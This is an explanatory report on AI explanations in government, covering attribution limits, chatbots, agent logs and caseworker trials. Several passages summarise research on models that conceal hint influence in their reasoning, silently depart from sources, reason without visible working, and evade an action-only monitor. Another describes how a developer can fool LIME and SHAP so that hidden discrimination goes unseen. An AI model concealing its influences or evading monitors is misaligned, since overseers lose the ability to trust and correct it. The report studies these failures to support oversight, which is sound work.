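A claimant who reported ten days late scores 40%, and the average is 10%, so the share is 30 points. Two different models could give the same score and average, and therefore the same share. In one, the score rises with every day of delay, so reporting a day earlier would lower her score. In the other, the score peaks at a week and then falls, because people with longer delays were often in hospital and made few other mistakes, so reporting a day earlier would raise her score.

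Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any number of features if the type of model is flexible enough. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the gap, and if the features don't interact, each must receive the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both. For any share and any behaviour close to the case, some model has both, so someone who sees only the share can't infer the behaviour. In symbols, any test based on the shares satisfies

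specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it gives a negative result when the model doesn't. The theorem means that if the test has to work for every model of that type, the two can't add up to more than 100%, which is what tossing a coin gives (50% for each).

Real models could be easier to explain than the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

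The theorem doesn't apply to linear models or to the original benefits model, whose features have only two values each. But an agency with a large neural network can't assume that a positive share means a lower value would have helped the claimant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed cases instead. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with a success rate above 90% and no false alarms. This result assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. An agency needs only one run to find out what the output would have been for one claimant if the report had been on time.

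*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends the argument to counterfactuals. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it lets the recipient rule out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals aren't informative for smooth functions of unlimited complexity. Both become informative if the model is simple enough, for example if the trees are shallow or the score can't change abruptly.

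The agency's letter to the claimant is still true if the model gives 20% for her claim with an on-time report, but she can't conclude from it that someone with a slightly different income would get a similar score. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is, so that people can safely draw wider conclusions. They think uninformative explanations are less of a problem for developers looking for faults than for people who rely on them in legal disputes.

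### Explanations that conceal discrimination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could make both methods produce misleading explanations. They began with models that classified people purely by a sensitive characteristic such as race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones, so the researchers built versions that still discriminated in real cases but not in artificial ones. The explanations looked harmless on all three datasets, which covered criminal defendants, American communities and loan applicants.

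An agency can also get a misleading explanation without anyone intending it. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands or coding race in a particular way, can change the importance SHAP assigns to a feature. An auditor who reads the code may see nothing suspicious in such common choices.

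In either case, auditors should check for discrimination before they look at explanations, by comparing the model's decisions about real applicants across groups, as Amsterdam did. This comparison doesn't depend on LIME or SHAP.

### When the explainer has a decision to defend

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as when a developer is looking for errors, everyone wants the explanation to be as useful as possible. In an adversarial context, the person asking for the explanation may use it to challenge the organisation that provides it, so the organisation has a reason to choose one that is hard to attack.

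The organisation can choose among many explanations, because it selects the method, its settings, the model and often the reference data. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. They argue that an outsider can't object that the organisation chose the wrong explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. An examiner who is allowed to run the model could check whether an explanation is consistent with it, but she would learn more by testing the model directly, so she wouldn't need the explanation.

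The argument is strongest against feature shares, since there is no uniquely correct way to divide up an interaction. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because what the model would have done with an on-time report has a definite answer. But the agency can still choose which true counterfactuals to disclose. It could tell the claimant only that an on-time report would have lowered her score to 20%. She can't dispute that she reported late, and without being told about the mismatch, she would not learn that a payslip could clear her.

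A public authority and a claimant are only partly adversaries. The authority must apply the law correctly and doesn't profit from wrongly cutting a benefit. When an employer sends its payroll file late, the caseworker and the claimant both benefit from finding the mistake. But Bordt and colleagues count public bodies among the organisations with opposing interests, and note that citizens, unlike customers, can't go elsewhere. An authority may have savings targets, a vendor may want its contract renewed, and officials may fear that an open answer will help people avoid checks. Rotterdam, for example, released its trained model only when it faced possible court action.

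Interests can also change during a case. A letter inviting someone to correct a record may become evidence in an appeal six months later. The agency should therefore choose its explanation method and settings before it knows who will complain, and use the same ones for everyone.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is true when someone disputes whether a feature deserves 25 points or 40, but not when a claimant proves that the payroll figure is wrong, because the agency can correct the figure and run the model again.

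### Replies to the critics

Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods help developers find faults. If LIME indicates that a model relies on the word "Posting", a developer can remove the word and see whether the output changes. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only some time. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who call the methods "fool's gold" by defending their use in medicine, where doctors and developers often share a goal.

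A second reply is to standardise how organisations report explanations. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that readers can see the assumptions behind the figures, and *The Attribution Impossibility* offers regulators and practitioners a template for disclosing instability. Disclosure alone still lets an organisation choose the settings that suit it. A regulator or a purchase contract could prevent this by fixing the settings in advance, for example by requiring every explanation to start from a claim with neither feature.

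*ExpProof* (2025), a direct response to Bordt and colleagues, goes further by offering technical guarantees. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the secret information behind it. A vendor could prove that it used the same model for the score and the explanation, and that it followed the stated procedure, while keeping the model confidential. That would be useful in disputes over trade secrets like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. However, the proof can't show that the procedure was suitable. An explanation that gave late reports no points would pass if the vendor had declared the other late reporters as its reference.

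*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes signed, tamper-evident records that tie each explanation to a particular version of a diagram of assumed causes. Such records would show whether anyone had changed an explanation after a complaint, but not whether there was a mistake from the start.

### Five checks before an explanation goes into a letter

An agency can run these checks on a sample of past cases before it uses an explanation method, and repeat them whenever it retrains the model. Someone other than the vendor should choose the cases.

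1. **Stability.** Run the method again on the same case with new random samples, then with a trivial change, such as one euro of income. If the score hardly moves but the main features or their directions change, the explanation is too unstable to send. If the score itself jumps, the explanation should change too.
2. **Agreement.** Run a second method with the same output, features and reference. Calculate feature agreement for the number of features that the letter will mention. Agreement is reassuring but proves little, because Slack and colleagues deceived LIME and SHAP with the same kind of model.
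3. **Randomisation.** Ask the developer to train a copy of the model on shuffled labels, and explain the same cases with it. If the explanations look much the same, reject the method. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, a related test that randomises the model's parameters works for any type of explanation whose similarity people can measure. Sarpong and Commey warn that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.
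4. **Prediction of changed cases.** Use the explanation to predict how the score will change if the facts change, then run the model and compare.
5. **Records.** Save everything that someone would need to produce the same explanation again.

The fourth check is the most useful for letters to claimants. For the claim that scores 60%, the table compares the model's behaviour with predictions from two explanations. The LIME figures come from the middle setting in the earlier example, and the SHAP figures use a claim with neither feature as the reference.

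| Change to the claim | Actual fall in score | LIME's prediction | Fall if SHAP shares were effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on time | 40 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Incomes match | 45 points | 35 points | 30 points |
| Both | 55 points | 65 points | 55 points |

LIME is wrong by 10 points each time. SHAP is wrong by 15 points for each single change but exactly right for both together. Which method looks more accurate therefore depends on which changes are tested. Sarpong and Commey report that published measures of faithfulness also often rank methods differently. The agency should test the changes that claimants are likely to ask about, which are usually single ones.

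The changed cases should also look like real files, since a model may behave oddly on combinations that never occur. Another test avoids this problem by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and training a new model without them. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall more than it does after random deletions. But training new models takes a lot of computing, and the method tests those models instead of the one that scored the claimant.

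If a list of factors fails these checks, the agency should leave it out of its letters. It can still tell the claimant which facts it used and what the score would have been if a particular fact had been different, as long as it has run the model to confirm each statement.

The records should include the versions of the model and the explanation software, the reference data, the number of samples, the random seed (the number that makes a random process repeatable) and, for LIME, the width. For counterfactuals, the agency should record which features the search was free to change and keep the results it decided not to send. Otherwise nobody can check later whether it chose the explanation that the claimant was least able to dispute.

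## Explaining language models and agents used in government

An agency can repeat an explanation later only if it can run the same model again. This is often impossible with language models, which are general-purpose systems that generate text, because many agencies use them through a provider's cloud service. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) that this arrangement lets an agency adopt AI without employing AI engineers, but gives it only limited control over how the system behaves.

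### What the deployer can still inspect

Suppose the fictional benefits agency buys a language model to answer questions, and a claimant asks whether she has to report a one-off bonus. Software searches the agency's guidance, picks out a few passages and adds them to her question, along with the agency's standing instructions, such as "answer only from these passages". The combined text is called the prompt. The model then generates an answer one piece at a time, each based on the prompt and the pieces before it.

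The agency can save and read the prompt. If the answer was wrong and the passage about bonuses was two years out of date, the old passage is a likely cause. The agency can test this by correcting the passage and asking again.

| Element | What the agency can usually inspect | What usually stays with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, version and settings | Parameters and internal activity |
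| Goals | The agency's own instructions and tests | What the provider rewarded during training |
| Training data | A general description at most | The texts themselves |
| Input data | The question, instructions and retrieved passages | Any instructions the provider adds |
| Output data | The answer, its links and any actions | Often the full written reasoning |
| Environment | Who uses the system, and what it may open or change | Changes to the provider's service |

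A government agency that buys an AI tool may know little about its training data. New York City's public register, the Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), describes the training data for all eight of the office's own tools as proprietary to a vendor. By contrast, the city's child welfare agency built its own model for choosing which investigations to review, and could report that it used about 815,000 past observations from 2012 to 2022.

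If an agency's chatbot gives worse answers to migrants, the cause could be the training data, the model's design or the wording of the prompt, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which. The agency can test the wording by changing it and asking again, but it depends on the provider to check the training data and the design.

An agency that uses a provider's model depends on the provider to keep it available. If the provider replaces that version, the agency can no longer rerun the query that produced a disputed answer. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, solves this problem because the agency can keep its own copy. The agency can also process sensitive files on its own computers if it has suitable hardware. But the parameters are just as hard to interpret as those of a closed model, and the developer may still keep the training data secret.

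### Why a model's own explanation is not evidence

If a caseworker asks a language model why it recommended checking a claim, the model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the recommendation.

To test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed suggestions from a supposed expert without mentioning them. The models they tested are now several generations old.

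In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some hints gave an answer as the user's opinion, while others put it in the question's metadata or presented it as improperly obtained information. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in an explanation doesn't show that it is honest.

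Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of these influenced answers acknowledged the hint, and this rate depended more on how the developer had trained the model than on its size.

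A keyword search also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A claimant or caseworker who sees only the answer is therefore less likely to learn about a hint than one who also sees the reasoning.

An agency could not use any of these percentages to judge how far to trust its own system. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, but in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young cites another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Results also vary with the scoring method, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

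*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) cautions that even when a model's reasoning looks honest because it includes a decision to follow a cue, this doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so these tests could exaggerate the problem. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary questions too, including justifications that left out a systematic bias in the model's answers. Reasoning models gave unfaithful reasoning less often than other models.

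Written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't reach the answer without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models simple and complex hints. The models often followed the simple hints without disclosing it, but rarely concealed their use of the complex ones, because they needed written steps to decode them. In a benefits office, a simple hint such as a colleague's note saying "I don't trust this one" could influence a model's recommendation without appearing in its reasoning, whereas a long calculation of someone's entitlement would be more likely to appear there.

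An agency can test for the note's influence without asking the model about it. It can run the same file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, because a language model's output can vary between identical runs. If the model recommends a check 18 times with the note and 6 times without it, the note had an effect, whatever reasons the model gave. Changing a case and comparing the results also works for numerical scores, but a language model needs more runs.

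### How much of the reasoning an agency can see

Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, from documentation checked in May 2026, that OpenAI supplied summaries but not the original text. Anthropic offered full and summarised versions, but some of its newest models left the reasoning out by default. Google displayed the reasoning in a console for developers. A summary is also generated text, so an agency that relies on one has to trust that it leaves out nothing important.

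The reasoning itself is also becoming less informative. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only 6-minute problems this way, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues expect this trend to continue as models become more intelligent, although their measures are imperfect.

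An agency can ask a provider what it knows about how reliable a model's written reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies five conditions that must all hold for monitoring of this reasoning to work, and proposes an indicator for each. If the provider can't report such indicators, the agency has little basis for treating the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

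Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity rather than relying on its written reasoning. Some of the work Young reviews suggests this activity can contain information about whether an answer is correct, even when the reasoning omits it. A provider might use such a signal to warn that an answer is unreliable, but the signal would not show a claimant which facts led to a decision. An agency using a cloud service can't look for the signal itself because it has no access to the internal activity. AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. For now, an agency shouldn't accept a vendor's promise to "look inside the model" as a substitute for reasons it can check.

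### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud service and, by 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports.

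In late March 2024, the investigative newsroom The Markup and its partner THE CITY revealed that the chatbot was giving unlawful advice. Besides the false answer about workers' tips, it told businesses they could refuse cash and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Days later, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot also said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. When asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, it said yes, as long as the owner assessed the damage and informed customers.

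The city explained the chatbot differently to different audiences. It gave visitors to the site a disclaimer, which it strengthened after the first reports. In the disclaimer, the city called the chatbot a beta product, advised people to check its answers against the links provided, and warned them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it wrongly answered yes, probably because the warning was on the web page and not in the text the model received.

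Mayor Eric Adams and an adviser told journalists that errors were a normal part of new technology. Adams said that "this is how it's done", and the adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of the online map service MapQuest. Microsoft said it was working with the city to make sure that answers were accurate and came from official documents. A spokesperson for the city's technology office stressed that the site had already given thousands of people accurate answers (Engadget, *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024).

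In September 2024, the technology commissioner, Matthew Fraser, gave the City Council a more useful account. He testified that his office recorded the questions, the accuracy of the answers, the number of users and the business areas users asked about, but not who the users were. The exchange appears in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). These records could have been used to explain individual errors properly.

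For example, the wrong answer about tips could have had three causes. If the search missed the page with the rule, the city would have to fix the search. If the page did not contain the rule, the city would have to rewrite the page. If the model contradicted the rule, the city would have to change the instructions or the model. The saved question and passages would show which it was. None of the city's public explanations went into this much detail, so business owners learned that the chatbot made mistakes but not which answers were likely to be wrong.

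### The dispute over the chatbot's accuracy

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), published on 30 December, covered the whole MyCity programme. By then the city had expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. When the auditors asked it about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information. They repeated the question and got a detailed answer. Reordering a few words in a question about summer camps also changed the result, as did writing "nyc" instead of "NYC".

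Officials told the auditors that a generative AI system may not always be consistent. That is true, but it could explain any inconsistency, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. It also leaves out causes the city controlled. The auditors pointed out that the office kept updating the underlying content, which could also change the answers.

The two sides also disagreed about basic figures:

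| Measure | The office's figure | The auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95%, as a share of questions recorded | 84.8% to 92.7%, as a share of questions asked (August 2025) |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of the 70 users who gave feedback |

The feedback figures are compatible because they use different denominators. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 who rated an answer were dissatisfied. That is 71% of the users who gave a rating, but only about 2.25% of the number of questions asked. Neither percentage is an error rate, since people who get a bad answer may be more likely to rate it, and a business owner who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

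The accuracy figures are more informative, but both rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate. The office's accuracy rate also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement". Its August report recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors easily found some. The auditors recommended structured testing to find such faults. The office replied that it already did such testing, but supplied only a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

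The city shut down the chatbot more because of its cost than because of the audit. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen its coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving (*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down, leaving a notice that the "beta test has ended" and a link to the city's main website. The notice didn't identify which past answers had been wrong, so it would not have alerted anyone who had followed one.

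By July, the city was continuing its other AI projects and expanding some, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). A law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess such tools and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June, but there was no sign of it yet.

### Answers that people can check

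A newer New York tool shows how a city can give a model a less demanding task. Since December 2025, people reporting a problem such as a pothole through the city's 311 app have been able to upload a photo. Microsoft's AI services suggest matching types of service request, and the user picks one, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation. The training data is as secret as MyCity's was, but a person can see at once whether the result is right, as with the Danish signature detector.

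For written answers, the nearest equivalent is to tie each statement to a source. The benefits agency could require its chatbot to quote the sentence of guidance that supports each answer, and use ordinary software to confirm that the sentence appears on the page. A claimant could then rely on the agency's own words, and an official could defend them.

Links alone are a weaker safeguard. MyCity's answers came with references, but the city still left business owners to discover any errors. A genuine quotation can also mislead if it comes from an outdated page or omits an exception in the next paragraph. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes another risk, in which a model that should stay faithful to a source silently departs from it. In such cases, GPT-4o's written reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure.

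The safest option is to use the model only to find the right page and then show text that an official has approved, but this limits the chatbot to questions that somebody has anticipated. Los Angeles made a similar trade-off. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz in 2024 that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and didn't use large language models for them.

### Tests on the agency's own cases

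A provider's general test scores don't show whether a model knows the local rules on tips or housing vouchers. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute MyCity's failure to a lack of testing on the city's own subject matter. An agency can write its own test from real questions, with answers that its lawyers or caseworkers have approved, and run it before launch and after every change to the model, instructions or documents.

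Testers need to run each question several times and in several wordings. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time. Ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty runs about 4%.

If the agency tests 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For the 2,200 questions that MyCity received in two months, that would be up to 22 wrong answers. The agency should therefore do more testing on questions where a mistake could make someone lose a home or a job than on questions about opening hours. It also has to keep adding new questions, because the public will ask things that nobody thought to include.

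Tests let an agency make statements such as "this system answers questions about reporting income correctly in 98% of our trials", but they don't explain why the system got a particular answer wrong. To explain that, the agency needs the saved prompt.

### Logs of what an agent did

An agent can act as well as answer, so an explanation has to cover each step. Suppose the benefits agency lets one handle late income reports, and a claimant complains about a letter accusing her of giving the wrong income. The log might look like this:

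| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Open the claim | Reported income for March |
| 10:02 | Query the payroll register | Wages for February |
| 10:03 | Compare the amounts | Mismatch |
| 10:04 | Send a letter | Text of the letter |

The second line shows that a late payroll file has again caused different months to be compared, and a caseworker can explain this from the log alone.

The log has to come from the systems that carried out the actions. If the agent writes its own summary afterwards, the agency has another generated text that may not match what happened. The log must also keep the data as it was when the agent acted. Once the employer's file arrives, the register will show March's wages, and the letter will look inexplicable without the earlier data.

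A log is less helpful when every input was correct. If the register had returned the right wages and the agent had sent the letter anyway, the table would show that the agent sent it but not why. Reading the actions also won't always reveal misconduct. AISI found that recent models told to break out of weakly protected test environments were more likely than earlier models to get past a monitor that checked only their actions.

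Agent logs can also be too long for staff to read in full. An agent that takes 50 steps on each of 10,000 claims a year produces 500,000 entries. Staff need automatic alerts for actions with serious consequences, such as stopping a payment, and a random sample of the rest to review.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents need oversight while they are running, since a review afterwards can't undo an action. The agency can build some of this oversight into the agent's permissions, for example by letting it draft letters but not send them. A caseworker who compared the draft with the register might then catch a mistake before it reached the claimant. However, these checks take up much of the time the agent saves, and the agency will be under pressure to relax the rule once the agent seems reliable.

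Evidence on whether such measures work in government is still scarce. Rystrøm and colleagues know of no evaluation that accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, and they describe Estonia's plans for Bürokratt as an early vision. An agency that introduces an agent now will have to produce much of the evidence itself, starting with tasks where it can reverse mistakes.

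## Giving explanations to caseworkers and measuring the effect

An agency that asks a caseworker to approve an AI agent's letters, or to check the claims a model has flagged, relies on her to notice when the system is wrong. Explanations are meant to help her do this, but even a faithful one may only make her more confident, or more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

A caseworker can rely on an AI system too much or too little. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Underreliance means ignoring correct output. Automation bias leads to overreliance, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. A caseworker makes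 an error of commission if she cuts a payment because of a false flag, although a payslip in the file contradicts it. She makes an error of omission if she misses an obvious overpayment because the model didn't flag it.

### Trials with benefits staff

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that tested chatbot advice on 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot, and the other 94 saw its suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that they could control how often the chatbot was right.

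| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers relied on the chatbot too little when it was right. On hard questions, those who saw a perfect chatbot scored only 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. They also relied on it too much when it was wrong. On easy questions, the control group got 75% right, but caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got only 30%. That comparison covers only four questions, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions.

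Caseworkers could not tell how accurate a chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Staff who can mute a model, as at the Danish Business Authority, might therefore mute an accurate one or keep an inaccurate one.

No group in this trial received explanations, so the trial can't show whether they would have helped. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check the answer themselves, and they are studying whether this improves accuracy. They also warn that staff may lack the time or motivation to check. Almost 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely.

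Another trial shows why an agency shouldn't rely on its staff's opinion of a tool. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The system suggested points to follow up, such as an accusation that a worker had fallen asleep on a night shift, and drafted questions for the claimant or employer. Officials who used it on real past cases rated it highly, and their results were substantially better than those in the historical files. But their work was no better or faster than that of a control group of colleagues who worked on the cases without it.

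If the agency had only surveyed its staff or compared the results with old files, it would have concluded that the system worked. The control group's results suggest that much of the improvement over the old files came from the test itself, perhaps because officials had more time or took more care. The system may still have made different officials' work more consistent.

Staff may also stop using a tool they like. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline.

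### Advice that matches what officials already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. This comparison can't rule out that people followed both too readily.

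The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect could return as the scandal fades from memory.

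In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers similarly trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. An officer who relies on her own judgement may reject faulty recommendations, but also correct ones that would have exposed her bias.

### Transparent models and missed errors

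*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model if they can see how it works. 3,800 people recruited online took part in four experiments on apartment prices. Everyone who had a model's help saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula used either two features or eight.

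People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

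This suggests that a short warning such as "these two incomes are from different months" may help a benefits caseworker more than a full list of weights. The evidence is indirect, because most caseworkers know more about claims than online participants know about New York apartments, and a formula differs from an explanation of one case.

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with a government task. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands without an algorithm, with advice from written rules they could inspect, or with advice from a machine-learning model that gave only its degree of certainty. Half of the advice was wrong.

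| | No algorithm | Machine learning | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.2 correct | 23.1 correct | 24.3 correct |
| Experienced participants | 25.2 correct | 26.2 correct | 27.3 correct |

Experience made a difference of about three decisions, while written rules added only about one compared with machine learning. Even with the rules in front of them, participants missed some mistakes.

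It is odd that bad advice helped, because advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no decision. The improvement probably came from something else on the screen, such as the rules, which could have reminded people what to check. The two systems also differed in more than their explanations. Most participants were master's students, and the "experienced" ones were those who had applied for a permit themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what effect years of deciding applications would have.

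### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

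In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to review newer experiments, all with generative AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
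| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second result matters less to an agency if the law requires a human decision, because the agency then can't use the AI alone.

The 2026 result on explanations is promising but exploratory. The experiments that included explanations may also have differed from the others in ways such as the task or the participants. A chatbot's explanation may teach someone the rule she needs, which a list of feature shares can't do. The researchers found the link only for gains over people working alone, and did not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two.

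In the 2024 analysis, whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI again with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agency could improve its caseworkers' use of a score by teaching them how payroll records go wrong, without changing the explanation.

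### Two agencies that gave staff a score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to select applications for manual review. One factor in the model was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the scores were high. An official who knows only that a file is "high-risk" has little specific to check, and may treat any small discrepancy as confirmation.

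Explanations might have alerted staff to the model's use of citizenship, but they would not have prevented the whole scandal. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the model, and the authority often reclaimed a full year's benefit from a family because of a minor mistake.

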